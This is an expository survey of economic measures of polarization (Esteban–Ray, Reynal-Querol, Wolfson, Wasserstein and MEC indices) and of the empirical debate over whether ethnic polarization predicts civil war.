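Kawada, Nakamura and Sunada (2018), in *A characterization of the Esteban–Ray polarization measures*, found a counterexample to a theorem that economists had relied on for more than two decades. They repaired the theorem by strengthening the merging axiom, which now requires the merger to raise polarization for any two positions close enough to a given point, and for all small groups below a certain fraction of the large group's size. The formula and the range of α did not change.

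Crespo and Raventós-Pujol object that both the original version and the repaired one let the small groups shrink without limit, as if people were infinitely divisible, when a group has to contain at least one person. The argument for a straight line relied on this unlimited shrinking to make the small groups' own identification negligible. If a group can't shrink below one person, the extra identification from a merger never vanishes, and it can outweigh a small loss from the way antagonism varies with distance.

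Without infinite divisibility, many more indices satisfy the axioms:

*P* = *K* Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ¹⁺ᵅ *p*ⱼ *f*(*d*ᵢⱼ)

Here *f* converts distance into alienation. It must start at zero, be continuous, never decrease, and never become less steep as distance grows. Squared distance and exponential growth both qualify. Any such function works with every α up to about 1.6, and squared distance works up to about 1.9.

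Crespo and Raventós-Pujol also show what each axiom requires of α and *f*. Given Condition H, the merging axiom is equivalent to α being above zero and doesn't restrict *f*. The drifting axiom is equivalent to the condition that each equal step in distance adds at least as much antagonism as the step before. The vanishing-middle axiom restricts α and *f* jointly, since its limit on α depends on how much antagonism grows when distance doubles. At α = 1, this axiom holds for any *f* that never decreases.

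The wider family also corrects some rankings. In their earlier example, where the middle group splits, the classical index falls for any α of at least 0.3, but the version with squared distance rises for every α up to 1.6. In another example, where people gather in two tight clusters around the points 1 and 2, the classical index falls for α above 0.5, but the squared version rises for α below 1.45.

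The correction is only partial. In the population of 30, 40 and 30, squaring distances turns the fall from 0.138 to 0.128 into a rise from 0.096 to 0.121. This happens to be the right order, mostly because squaring makes moderate distances count for less and so lowers the score before the move. It doesn't help the index recognize a cluster. The formula still treats people 0.05 apart as belonging to separate groups, and the score still jumps to 0.25 when they close the last gap.

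In large populations, the wider family also satisfies the merging axiom only in a weak sense. Suppose a population consists of two individuals with slightly different positions and a group of a million people elsewhere. With squared distance and α = 1, merging the two individuals raises polarization only if the gap between them is less than about 0.2 per cent of their distance from the large group. The axiom allows this because it requires only that merging raise polarization when the gap is below some threshold, however small. Someone who thinks merging should raise polarization even when groups are merely near each other has reason to keep the classical formula.

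Crespo and Raventós-Pujol conjecture that the 2004 theorem depends on a similar assumption, because its proof lets the number of people in a cluster become arbitrarily small.

Both theorems also assume that polarization is a sum of antagonisms between pairs, which the axioms don't require. Duclos and colleagues note that several measures of other kinds satisfy their four axioms. *Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* (2026) bases its index on the effort people would need to reach agreement, and this index satisfies all three of the 1994 axioms when both of its parameters are at least 1. Anyone who accepts the axioms but doubts the psychology of identification and alienation can therefore use a different index.

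### Distances that don't fit on a line

The 1994 theorem applies to positions on a line, such as incomes, but languages, religions and combinations of political views usually can't be placed on a line. Huremović and Ozkes extend the theorem to networks, in which each group is a node and the distance between two groups is the length of the shortest path between them. For example, if legislators vote on three bills, each combination of votes can be a node, and the distance between two combinations is the number of bills on which they differ.

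The merging and drifting axioms carry over with small changes, but the vanishing-middle axiom is harder to adapt. On a line, two groups on opposite sides of a middle group, each at distance *d* from it, must be 2*d* apart, whereas in a network they can be any distance apart up to 2*d*. Three unrelated languages, for example, might all be equally far from one another, so that none is in the middle. Huremović and Ozkes require polarization to rise whenever people move in equal numbers from one group to two others that are even slightly farther from each other than from the group they left.

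Only α = 1 passes this test. With three groups that are all almost exactly 1 apart, moving from group sizes of 30, 40 and 30 to 40, 20 and 40 lowers the score from 0.382 to 0.375 at α = 0.5. At α = 1.5, moving from 20, 60 and 20 to 30, 40 and 30 lowers it from 0.140 to 0.130. At α = 1, both moves raise it. If *q* is the share of each of the two growing groups, the score at α = 1 is 2*q* − 6*q*² + 6*q*³, and its slope is 2(1 − 3*q*)², which is never negative.

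The permitted range of α depends on how strong the axiom is. The range widens if polarization has to rise only when the two receiving groups are much farther from each other than from the middle group. If the axiom applies only when they are twice as far apart, as on a line, the range is the original one, up to about 1.6. The stricter version also covers three nearly equidistant groups, and a reader who doesn't think such groups have a "middle" that can vanish has little reason to accept it.

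Still, other arguments support α = 1. The extra axiom from 1994 requires α to be at least 1, and the 2004 theorem requires it to be at most 1. Esteban and Ray later arrived at the same value in a model of conflict intensity, and again by adding a fifth axiom to the 2004 set. In networks, α = 1 is the only value that always gives the highest score to an even split between the two most distant groups. Huremović and Ozkes conclude that studies of ethnic or linguistic distance should use α = 1, as Desmet and colleagues did for redistribution. They also conclude that the other values Alesina and colleagues tried may not be appropriate for such data.

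## The Reynal-Querol index and the test against civil wars

The Esteban–Ray index needs a distance between every pair of groups, and researchers seldom have a good one for ethnic or religious groups. In 2002 Marta Reynal-Querol proposed a version that records only whether two people belong to the same group. Several large studies had found no clear link between fractionalization and civil war, although many people expect ethnic divisions to lead to war. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol suspected that these studies had used the wrong index, so they reexamined the question with the new one in *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars* (2005).

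### The formula and its ties

Take the Esteban–Ray formula with α = 1 and set the distance between any two different groups to 1. The index is then the sum of *p*ᵢ²*p*ⱼ over all pairs of different groups. For any group *i*, the shares of the other groups add up to 1 − *p*ᵢ, so the double sum shrinks to a single one. Multiplying by 4 makes the highest possible score 1:

*RQ* = 4 Σᵢ *p*ᵢ²(1 − *p*ᵢ)

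According to Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, α = 1 is the only exponent that preserves a version of the Esteban–Ray axioms when all distances are 0 or 1. Huremović and Ozkes arrived at the same value for networks. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol leave out distance because, they argue, it is very hard to measure between ethnic groups, and the line between "we" and "you" matters more than how far apart the two sides are.

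The index is also an average over people. Each person contributes 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their own group's share of the population. The contribution is highest, at 1, when the group is half the population, and it falls by the same amount whether the share is above or below one half by a given distance.

| Test population | Fractionalization | Esteban–Ray (α = 1) | Reynal-Querol |
|---|---|---|---|
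| Near-consensus | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Two extreme camps | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Two moderate camps | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Ten-way spread | 0.90 | 0.037 | 0.36 |

Both two-camp populations get the maximum because the index ignores the distance between groups. More surprisingly, Near-consensus, where nine people in ten agree, scores the same as Ten-way spread, where no more than one person in ten holds any given position. They tie because each member of a group contributes 0.36 whether the group makes up 10 or 90 per cent of the population. Similarly, four equal groups tie with a population split 75 to 25, and in general *k* equal groups tie with two groups whose shares are 1/*k* and 1 − 1/*k*.

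Giving both populations the same score may be acceptable for predicting organized fighting, since neither contains two evenly matched blocs. But a mediator can't tell from a score of 0.36 whether a population is almost unanimous or thoroughly fragmented.

With two groups, the Reynal-Querol index is twice the fractionalization score. With three or more, the two measures can move in opposite directions. If a group with share *p* divides into factions with shares *a* and *b*, the Reynal-Querol index falls by 4*ab*(2 − 3*p*), so splitting a group lowers the index if the group has less than two-thirds of the population. In the "Two extreme camps" example, splitting one camp into two equal factions lowers the index from 1 to 0.875, although fractionalization rises.

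The two indices also differ widely in real countries. In Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's data, Guatemala is 55 per cent Ladino and 42 per cent Maya, plus some small groups. It scores 0.96 on the Reynal-Querol index and 0.52 on fractionalization. Kenya, which has many smaller groups, scores 0.38 and 0.89. Across countries, the two indices rise together at low levels of diversity, are uncorrelated in the middle range and move in opposite directions at high levels.

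### Polarization and the incidence of civil war

The political scientist Donald Horowitz argued in 1985 that ethnic conflict is most severe where a large minority faces a majority, and milder in societies that are very homogeneous or very diverse. The Reynal-Querol index can reproduce this pattern, but fractionalization can't because it keeps rising with diversity. An earlier draft by Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found that nine of the ten most ethnically polarized countries had a civil war between 1960 and 1995, compared with four of the ten most fractionalized.

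Their main analysis covers 138 countries from 1960 to 1999, divided into five-year periods, for a total of 846 observations. A period counts as a civil war period if a government fought an armed opponent inside the country, with at least 25 battle deaths in a year and at least 1,000 over the whole conflict. About 14 per cent of periods met this definition. They used a logit model, which estimates how each variable changes the odds of war, and controlled for income, population, primary exports, mountainous terrain, democracy and whether part of the country is cut off from the capital.

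| Indices in the model | Coefficient on ethnic polarization | Coefficient on ethnic fractionalization |
|---|---|---|
| Fractionalization only | – | 1.19 (z = 1.89) |
| Polarization only | 2.37 (z = 2.97) | – |
| Both | 2.28 (z = 2.23) | 0.17 (z = 0.19) |

The z value is the coefficient divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when z exceeds about 1.96. Fractionalization on its own falls just short of that threshold, so the table is weak evidence that fractionalization is unrelated to war. But once the model includes polarization, fractionalization adds almost no explanatory power.

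In the model with both indices, a rise in polarization of one standard deviation (0.24) increases the estimated probability of civil war by 67 per cent. A rise from the average score of 0.51 to Guinea's 0.84 almost doubles the probability.

Polarization stayed significant when Montalvo and Reynal-Querol used other lists of ethnic groups, including the one Alesina and colleagues compiled, and under most other definitions of civil war. The result was less secure without sub-Saharan Africa. With fractionalization also in the model, the coefficient on polarization was then 1.98, but its z value was only 1.32, too low to be significant. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol reply that fractionalization only increases the standard error, and polarization is significant when they leave fractionalization out. Still, their data can't separate the two indices well outside sub-Saharan Africa.

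### Does polarization start wars or prolong them?

Schneider and Wiesehomeier, in a comment also titled *Ethnic Polarization, Potential Conflict, and Civil Wars*, object mainly to what the analysis counts. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol study incidence, or whether a war was going on in a given five-year period, so a war that lasts twenty years counts at least four times. Most other studies of civil war look at onset, or whether a new war began. The conditions that start a war may differ from those that keep it going, and a country already at war is much more likely to be at war the next year than a peaceful country is.

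When Schneider and Wiesehomeier reran the five-year analysis with onset instead of incidence, the coefficient on ethnic polarization fell from 2.29 to 0.88, with a standard error of 1.05. This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or to rule out an effect as large as the original.

They then switched to yearly data and Fearon's list of groups. To model dependence over time directly, they included the number of years a country had been at peace and let the risk of war vary smoothly with it.

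| Outcome in the yearly data | Coefficient on ethnic polarization | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence of civil war | 1.85 | 0.70 |
| Onset of civil war | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Onset of any conflict with 25 battle deaths in a year | 1.05 | 0.52 |

The link between polarization and incidence remains significant at the 1 per cent level when the model accounts for time dependence. It loses significance only when the outcome is the onset of larger wars. The onset coefficient for smaller conflicts is almost identical but is significant because its standard error is smaller, and the yearly data contain about twice as many outbreaks at the lower threshold (around 140, against 70). Schneider and Wiesehomeier conclude that polarization helps to determine how long wars last but does not cause armed violence. Their estimates support only the weaker claim that there is poor evidence for an effect on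 the outbreak of large wars.

Schneider and Wiesehomeier also dispute how Montalvo and Reynal-Querol defined the groups. For religion, the original data merged Protestants and Catholics into "Christians" but treated syncretic cults, which blend elements of several religions, as a separate category. Recoding changed the United Kingdom's score from 0.14 to 0.55 and Peru's from 0.88 to 0.36. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol report a significant effect of ethnic polarization with the Alesina data, but Schneider and Wiesehomeier found none with any definition of the outcome. They couldn't trace the discrepancy because they didn't know which groups the original index included.

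*Ethnicity and Conflict* (Esteban, Mayoral and Ray, 2012) later tested the disputed link between polarization and onset, using a polarization index that includes distances between groups. It counted an onset only after at least two, five or eight years without conflict. Polarization was highly significant in all three cases, with coefficients between 7.3 and 7.9. These aren't comparable with the coefficients above, because this index has a maximum of 0.25 instead of 1. The tests used the threshold of 25 deaths a year, at which Schneider and Wiesehomeier had also found an effect, so they don't resolve the disagreement about large wars.

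Esteban and colleagues also doubt that the onset of conflict can be sharply defined. A country may go through a failed negotiation, an insurgency and a crackdown before deaths reach 25 in a year, and that year may not differ much from the ones that follow. They prefer to study incidence and to control for conflict in the previous period, a control the 2005 analysis did not include.

### Fighting over public and private prizes

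Earlier researchers had mostly chosen between indices by seeing which one fitted the data. Esteban and Ray (2011), in *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, instead started from a model of how people behave in a conflict and worked out which indices should matter.

In the model, several groups fight over a budget. Part of it is a public prize, which lets the winning group choose one policy for everyone, such as a state religion or an official language. The rest is a private prize, such as oil revenue, which the winners divide among themselves. AI agents could likewise compete over a rule that binds every user or over a fixed pool of money. The public fraction of the prize is λ, so the groups fight only over policy when λ = 1 and only over money when λ = 0.

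Each person decides how much time, money or risk to put into the fight, and each extra unit is a greater burden than the one before. A group's chance of winning equals its share of all the resources spent. People care about their own payoff and, to a degree called cohesion (κ), about the payoffs of others in their group. (Esteban and Ray call it α, but that letter already stands for the exponent in their polarization index.) At κ = 0 people consider only themselves, and at κ = 1 they value every group member's payoff as much as their own. Cohesion can represent altruism, but also the promises, threats and monitoring that stop members from leaving the fighting to others.

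For a large population, the intensity of conflict is approximately

*C* ≈ κ[λ*P* + (1 − λ)*F*]

*C* is the value of the resources the average person spends on the conflict, relative to the value of the prize. *F* is fractionalization. *P* is the Esteban–Ray index with an exponent of 1, the sum of *p*ᵢ²*p*ⱼ*d*ᵢⱼ. The distance *d*ᵢⱼ here is what a member of group *i* loses by living under group *j*'s preferred policy instead of their own group's.

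The derivation shows why the two indices divide the work in this way. Suppose group *i* wins instead of group *j*. Each member of group *i* gains λ*d*ᵢⱼ from the better policy. Each also gains (1 − λ)/*p*ᵢ from the private prize, because a smaller group has fewer people to share it with. A member who cares about the group multiplies this gain by the number of people who enjoy it, which in a large population is proportional to κ*p*ᵢ. The product is

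κ[λ*p*ᵢ*d*ᵢⱼ + (1 − λ)]

Weighting each pair of groups by *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ and summing gives κλ*P* for the public prize and κ(1 − λ)*F* for the private one. Group size cancels out of the private part but remains in the public part, which gives *P* the squared share that distinguishes polarization. Distance drops out of the private part because a losing group gets none of the private prize, whichever group wins.

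This also partly answers the objection to identification that small groups are sometimes better than large ones at collective action. In the model, small groups do have an advantage when the prize is private, since each member has more to gain. When the prize is public, a victory benefits more people in a large group without giving any of them less, so a cohesive large group has more reason to fight.

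The type of prize changes the ranking of the test populations. The table assumes that cohesion is full (κ = 1) and that living under the policy at the opposite end of the scale is as bad for a person as losing an equal share of the budget.

| Test population | Private prize (λ = 0) | Half and half (λ = 0.5) | Public prize (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-consensus | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Two extreme camps | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
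| Two moderate camps | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Ten-way spread | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

The ten-way spread produces the most intense conflict when the groups fight over money and the least intense when they fight over policy. Two extreme camps produce more intense conflict than the ten-way spread once λ passes about 0.65. This threshold depends on how much people mind the other side's policy compared with losing money.

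In smaller populations, the formula has two more terms:

λ(1 − κ)*G*/*n* + (1 − λ)(1 − κ)(*k* − 1)/*n*

*G* is the Greenberg index, *n* is the number of people and *k* is the number of groups. These terms describe the effort people make purely for themselves, and both shrink towards zero as the population grows. If people in a large population care only about themselves, conflict disappears, because nobody's contribution changes the outcome enough to justify the effort.

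The formula is an approximation because it assumes that people in every group spend the same amount. Esteban and Ray compared it with exact solutions for randomly generated societies with five groups. When all groups were equally far apart, the formula's results had a correlation with the exact solutions of 0.99 for a purely private prize and 0.88 for a purely public one. The formula underestimates conflict when the prize is mostly private, because small groups then spend more per person than it assumes. It tends to overestimate conflict when the prize is mostly public. The model assumes that the conflict is already under way, so it cannot help settle the dispute over onset.

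### The test on 138 countries

Esteban and colleagues tested the formula on 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, again in five-year periods, with 1,125 observations in the main analysis. They took the ethnic groups from Fearon and used distances between languages as a stand-in for how much groups disagree about policy. A past war can create hostility, so an index based on surveys of hostility could partly measure the outcome it was supposed to explain. They counted a period as having conflict if at least 25 people died in battle in any of its years.

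| Index | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization (*P*) | 7.39 | 0.001 |
| Fractionalization (*F*) | 1.30 | 0.012 |
| Greenberg index divided by population (*G*/*n*) | −4.80 | 0.068 |

The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true coefficient were zero. Polarization has a much larger coefficient than fractionalization but varies over a much smaller range, so their effects are similar in size. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarization raises the probability of conflict from about 13 to 29 per cent, with the other variables at their averages. The same move in fractionalization raises it from 12 to 25 per cent. Removing Africa, Asia or Latin America from the data left both effects significant.

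The negative sign on the Greenberg term is awkward for the model. The term's weight in the formula is λ(1 − κ), which can be negative only if κ is above 1, meaning that people care more about other members of their group than about themselves. The 2011 model limits κ to between 0 and 1, while the 2012 study allows higher values. Esteban and colleagues suggest that the conflicts in the data are a selected sample, because a rebellion that couldn't get its members to take part would never have reached 25 deaths. This is plausible, but the estimate is only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence for any claim about how people weigh themselves against their group.

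Fractionalization is significant here but was not in Montalvo and Reynal-Querol's 2005 study, partly because *P* accounts for the distances between groups and the Reynal-Querol index does not. When Esteban and colleagues replaced *P* with the Reynal-Querol index (without the factor of 4), the index had a highly significant coefficient of 7.13, and fractionalization lost its significance. When they included both polarization indices in the model, both were significant.

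The Reynal-Querol index did much worse when every language counted as a separate group, which gave Mexico 291 groups instead of Fearon's four. The index with distances kept its effect, with a coefficient of 8.26, while the Reynal-Querol index had a coefficient of 1.09 and a p-value of 0.56. Fractionalization wasn't significant either. Like fractionalization, the Reynal-Querol index is sensitive to how finely a researcher divides people. It can work about as well as an index with distances if somebody has already merged the groups that hardly differ.

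The model predicts that both indices matter, but that polarization matters more in countries where the prize is public and fractionalization more where it is private. To test this, Esteban and colleagues estimated λ for each country. They measured the private prize by oil reserves per person, and the public prize by the power of whoever runs the state, judged by autocracy, weak limits on the executive, and poor protection of political rights and civil liberties. They then multiplied the measure of power by income per person to put it in money terms.

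Polarization multiplied by the estimated λ had a coefficient of 17.38 (p = 0.001), and fractionalization multiplied by 1 − λ had a coefficient of 2.53 (p = 0.003). The two indices on their own were no longer significant. A 2012 review by the same three economists, also titled *Ethnicity and Conflict*, interprets this as a sign that ethnic differences matter because people use them to restrict power or wealth to one group, and not because of ancient hatreds. Coefficients that are indistinguishable from zero are weak evidence for that conclusion. Ancient hatreds could also be strongest in countries where the state is most worth capturing.

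The evidence on cohesion is more limited. Esteban and colleagues estimated cohesion from answers to the World Values Survey about social norms, helping others and attachment to the local community, which reduced the sample to 53 countries. Both indices were significant when multiplied by cohesion and the relevant part of the prize. In the review, which also controls for regions and changes over time, the polarization term was only marginally significant for armed conflict (p = 0.087) and the fractionalization term was not significant (p = 0.164). Both terms better explained a broader index of unrest that includes riots, strikes and assassinations.

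### Which groups fight over which prize

A country's score combines all its groups, so the country studies can't show whether large groups fight over power and small ones over money. *Groups in conflict* (Mayoral and Ray, 2022) exam ​ines the groups themselves, using data on 1,475 pairs of an ethnic group and a country, in 145 countries from 1960 to 2006. Overall, a group's size was not significantly related to how often it fought the state.

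Their model has two sides, a group that may rebel and the rest of society. If society divides a private prize equally among its members, a small group can do better by fighting. It will probably lose, but its chance of winning is high compared with the small share it would get in peace. For a public prize, the peaceful compromise gives each side half of what it wants. Only a large group then gains by fighting, one with more than about 62 per cent of the population if the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort.

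Mayoral and Ray measured the private prize by the value of oil in a group's homeland and the public prize by the lack of political and civil rights in the country. They compared groups within the same country and year, which controls for anything that affects the whole country equally. As the model predicts, the relation between group size and conflict was more negative where the homeland had more oil (p = 0.022) and more positive where the country had fewer rights (p = 0.036).

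The effects are modest. Where rights are strongest and a group has a lot of oil, an increase of one standard deviation in group size lowers the probability of conflict in a given year by about 4 per cent. Where rights are weakest and there is no oil, the same increase raises it by 5.5 per cent. But these effects can build up over time, because a group that fights in one year is very likely to fight in the next.

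Oil might also matter because it pays for weapons, which small groups would otherwise struggle to buy. Mayoral and Ray point out that this would only reduce the advantage of large groups, whereas in their data small groups with a lot of oil fight more than large ones. The evidence for public prizes depends more on the choice of measure. Results were similar when autocracy or a group's exclusion from power replaced the lack of rights as the measure, but when child mortality was used as a sign of poor public services, the effect was no longer significant once the model included oil (p = 0.142).

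### What comparisons between countries cannot show

None of these studies assigned ethnic divisions at random, so other differences between countries could explain part of the results. Using language distances reduces the risk of reverse causation, since a recent war can't change which language family a group belongs to. But old migrations and empires may have shaped both a country's mix of languages and the weakness of its state. According to the review, researchers have used 85 different variables to explain civil conflict, and no model can include them all.

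The evidence is also more limited than the number of observations suggests. A country's ethnic makeup hardly changes over a few decades, so the 1,125 observations in the 2012 study contain only about 138 different polarization scores. The researchers adjust their standard errors for repeated observations of the same country, but they still can't observe many countries before and after a large change in polarization.

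The outcome measure applies the same threshold of 25 deaths to India as to a small island state. The studies control for population, but this corrects the bias only roughly. The country data also do not separate ethnic wars from other wars. Esteban and colleagues mention China, Haiti and Korea, which had conflicts despite low scores on both polarization and fractionalization.

Their review illustrates the size of the effect by comparing Germany, the country with the median polarization score, with Niger, which is at the 90th percentile. Moving from Germany's score to Niger's raises the predicted probability of conflict from about 16 to 27 per cent, with the other variables at their averages. No government could make that change while holding everything else constant, and the estimate doesn't show what would happen if two of Niger's groups merged or formed an alliance.

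## Measuring distance from consensus or from an even split

Fractionalization and the Esteban–Ray index add up differences between pairs of people. Other indices measure how far the whole population is from a reference state, such as everyone in agreement or half the people at each end of the scale. Economists began building these indices to find out whether the middle class was shrinking.

### The shrinking middle class

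In the 1980s Lester Thurow counted American households with incomes between 75 and 125 per cent of the median. Their share of all households fell from 28.2 per cent in 1967 to 23.7 per cent by 1983. Another economist, Levy, instead measured the share of all income going to the middle three-fifths of families, and found that it had stayed between 52 and 54 per cent since 1945.

Foster and Wolfson (1992), in *Polarization and the Decline of the Middle Class*, show that Levy's measure can stay the same when incomes spread away from the middle. If incomes spaced evenly from $10,000 to $30,000 are stretched evenly to run from zero to $40,000, the middle three-fifths still receive three-fifths of all income, although their incomes now cover a range of $24,000 instead of $12,000. Thurow's count would register the change, but his range is arbitrary, and another range might give the opposite answer.

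They solve this by comparing every range. One country is more polarized than another only if every income range around the median, measured in percentages of the median, contains no larger a share of its population than of the other country's, and at least one range contains a smaller share. Many pairs of countries can't be ranked this way. But for populations with the same median, the ranking depends only on the order of the positions, so it also works on scales where the size of the gaps has no meaning.

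This test captures what Foster and Wolfson call increased spread, in which people move away from the median. It gives no answer when incomes bunch together on one side of the median, because the people nearest the median move away from it while those farther out move closer. Foster and Wolfson call this increased bipolarity and argue that it should raise polarization too. Their index, usually known as Wolfson's index, responds to both:

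*W* = (*μ*/*m*)(*G*_between − *G*_within)

Here *μ* is the mean income and *m* the median. *G*_between is the part of the Gini coefficient due to the gap between the poorer and richer halves of the population, and *G*_within is the part due to differences inside the halves. Some papers multiply the whole formula by a constant. In Esteban and Ray's society with incomes from 1 to 10, the move to 3 and 8 leaves *G*_between at 0.23 and cuts *G*_within from 0.07 to 0. Wolfson's index therefore rises from 0.15 to 0.23, while the Gini coefficient falls.

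Dividing by the median makes sense for incomes, since people don't become more divided when a currency change doubles every income, but it makes no sense for opinions, because the zero on an opinion scale is arbitrary. A population split into two extreme camps scores 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Renumbering the scale from 1 to 2 raises the median from 0.5 to 1.5 and lowers the score to 0.17. A population near consensus has a median of 0 and therefore no score, but reversing the scale gives it a score of 0.01.

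Esteban and Ray give a similar example for an index by Wang and Tsui, which in its simplest form is the average distance from the median, divided by the median. Three equal groups at 0, 1 and 4 score 1.33, while their mirror image, at 0, 3 and 4, scores 0.44. This may be acceptable for incomes, since one group much richer than the other two is not the same as one much poorer, but a score for political positions would depend on which end of the scale the researcher calls left.

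Leaving out the division solves this. Wolfson's index is then 0.01 for Near-consensus, 0.25 for Two extreme camps, 0.05 for Two moderate camps and 0.09 for Ten-way spread, and shifting or flipping the scale does not change these values.

### The cost of reaching an even split

Public opinion researchers widely agree that a population is most polarized when it is split evenly between the two ends of the scale. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (Lee and Sobel, 2024) measures the distance to that even split directly, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement of people along the scale needed to turn one distribution into another. The even split takes the least movement to reach when the lower half of the population goes to the bottom and the upper half goes to the top, because any other plan makes some people cross paths, which adds movement.

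An exponent *p* of at least 1 determines how the cost of a move grows with its length. The distance, *W*ₚ, is the *p*-th root of the average of each person's move raised to the power *p*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the index is

*I*ₚ = 1 − 2^(1/*p*) × *W*ₚ

It equals 1 for an even split and 0 for a population that is as far from one as possible.

Lee and Sobel set out five axioms. Three require that the index depend only on the distribution, that the underlying distance be a metric, and that this distance grow in proportion when the scale is stretched. The other two, which are close to Foster and Wolfson's conditions, require that polarization not fall when people move away from the centre, or when people on one side of it bunch together without changing their average position.

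At *p* = 1, bunching doesn't change the score, because it moves one person farther from the end of the scale and another closer by the same amount. The index satisfies the axiom only because the axiom allows the score to stay the same. At *p* = 2, longer distances count disproportionately more, so bunching raises the score.

Measuring distance from an even split can give a positive disagreement score to people who all agree. Reaching an even split takes a hundred moves of half the scale if everyone starts at the midpoint, and fifty moves of the whole scale if everyone starts at one end. At *p* = 1 the two distances are equal, and both populations score 0. At *p* = 2 the hundred short moves add up to a smaller distance, so unanimity at the midpoint scores 0.29, well above the 0.11 for Near-consensus. Lee and Sobel defend this by citing evidence that people with extreme opinions are harder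 to move. That would be a reason to use the index to judge how easily a population could become divided, but it is a poor reason to score a unanimous population as disagreeing.

The result also depends on the choice of centre. Lee and Sobel mostly use the median, which makes the reference state an even split, but they also allow a neutral point on the scale. In that case, the reference state puts everyone below the neutral point at the bottom of the scale and everyone above it at the top, however many there are on each side. With the centre at 0.5, nobody in Near-consensus would have to move, so it would count as fully polarized.

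Lee and Sobel applied the median version to a survey from the winter of 2020–21 that asked people in 11 countries whether governments should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. The United States and Britain were the most polarized, and China, India and France the least. France scored higher than China at *p* = 1 but lower at *p* = 2, partly because Chinese answers clustered more strongly on both sides of the median.

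### The effort needed to agree

*Minimal Effort to Consensus (MEC) polarization measure* starts from the opposite reference state. It defines polarization as the least effort that would bring everyone to a single position *y*:

MEC = the minimum over *y* of Σᵢ *p*ᵢᵅ |*x*ᵢ − *y*|ᵝ

Here *x*ᵢ is the position of group *i*. In the simplest form both parameters are 1, and the score is the average distance people have to move to the meeting point. A median minimizes this average, because shifting the meeting point towards the side with more people shortens the move for more people than it lengthens it for. If 20 people stand at 0, 30 at 0.8 and 50 at 1, they can meet at 0.8. Twenty people then move 0.8 and fifty move 0.2, so the average move is 0.26.

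| Test population | Effort per person (α = β = 1) | Wasserstein index, *p* = 1 | Wasserstein index, *p* = 2 | Effort with α = 2, β = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-consensus | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| Two extreme camps | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.225 |
| Two moderate camps | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| Ten-way spread | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.024 |

The Wasserstein index at *p* = 1 is twice the effort per person. In a population with median *m* on a scale from 0 to 1, someone in the lower half at position *x* is *m* − *x* from the median and *x* from the bottom, which adds up to *m*. For someone in the upper half, the distances to the median and the top add up to 1 − *m*. The average of *m* and 1 − *m* is one half, so a population that moves away from consensus gets closer to an even split by the same amount. Esteban and Ray (2005) had already noted in *A Comparison of Polarization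 Measures* that indices of this family could be read as distance from consensus or as closeness to an even split.

Near-consensus and Two moderate camps both score 0.10, because ten people crossing the whole scale move the same total distance as a hundred people each crossing a tenth of it. The two parameters break this tie in opposite directions. Raising β gives long moves weight out of proportion to their length, since people may resist a change that looks like joining the other side. At β = 2, with α still at 1, the score is the variance, which is 0.09 for Near-consensus and 0.01 for Two moderate camps. Raising α instead gives large groups weight out of proportion to their size, much as identification does in the Esteban–Ray index. At α = 2 and β = 1, Near-consensus scores 0.01 and Two moderate camps 0.05.

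Which population is more divided depends on two numbers the researcher picks. The paper favors α = 2 and β = 1.15 because no other pair tested agreed better with Koudenburg and colleagues' expert ratings, but says this choice still lacks a theoretical justification.

Besides the score, the calculation returns the meeting point, which could be useful to a mediator. With 49 people at 0 and 52 at 1, the simplest form puts the meeting point at 1, so the 49 make the entire concession. With both parameters at 2, the meeting point moves to 0.53. But in any population of two unequal groups, the smaller one bears the greater share of the effort, whatever the parameters. The meeting point is the agreement that takes the least effort, and a minority may have good reasons to call it unfair.

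When α is above 1, a few people can move to an extreme and lower the score. Suppose 40 people are at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75, with α and β both set to 2. If one of the 60 moves to 1, the score falls from 0.0277 to 0.0274, because a group of one has almost no weight and the group that person left is smaller. The score stays below its starting value until about 17 people have moved, and it reaches 0.046 if all 60 do. At α = 1 and β = 2, even the first person to move raises the score.

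The paper presents this behavior as consistent with Esteban and Ray's view that small groups contribute little to polarization. But the behavior is a serious drawback for anyone who wants early warning of polarization, since a sixth of the population could become extremists before the score rose above its starting value.

### Polarization around a chosen point

*A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (Ginzburg, 2025) lets the researcher replace the median with another centre that may matter more, such as the neutral answer on a survey or the line between the far right and everyone else. Its test is much the same as Foster and Wolfson's. One electorate is at least as polarized as another around a point if every interval containing that point holds no larger a share of its voters than of the other's.

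Around 0.5, this test ranks only two of the six pairs of test populations, placing Two extreme camps above both Two moderate camps and Ten-way spread. It can't rank those last two against each other. The interval from 0.42 to 0.58 contains twenty members of Ten-way spread and nobody from Two moderate camps, but the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 contains the same twenty and all hundred members of Two moderate camps. It is reasonable to leave such pairs unranked, because their order depends on how widely one defines the centre.

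Ginzburg adds a numerical score for comparing any two electorates. It amounts to the average distance from the chosen point, with each person's distance divided by the largest distance possible on their side. With 0.5 as the chosen point, Two moderate camps scores 0.20, Ten-way spread 0.56 and Two extreme camps 1. Near-consensus also scores 1, as would a population in which everyone stood at 0, because the score measures how far people are from the point but not whether they are on opposite sides of it.

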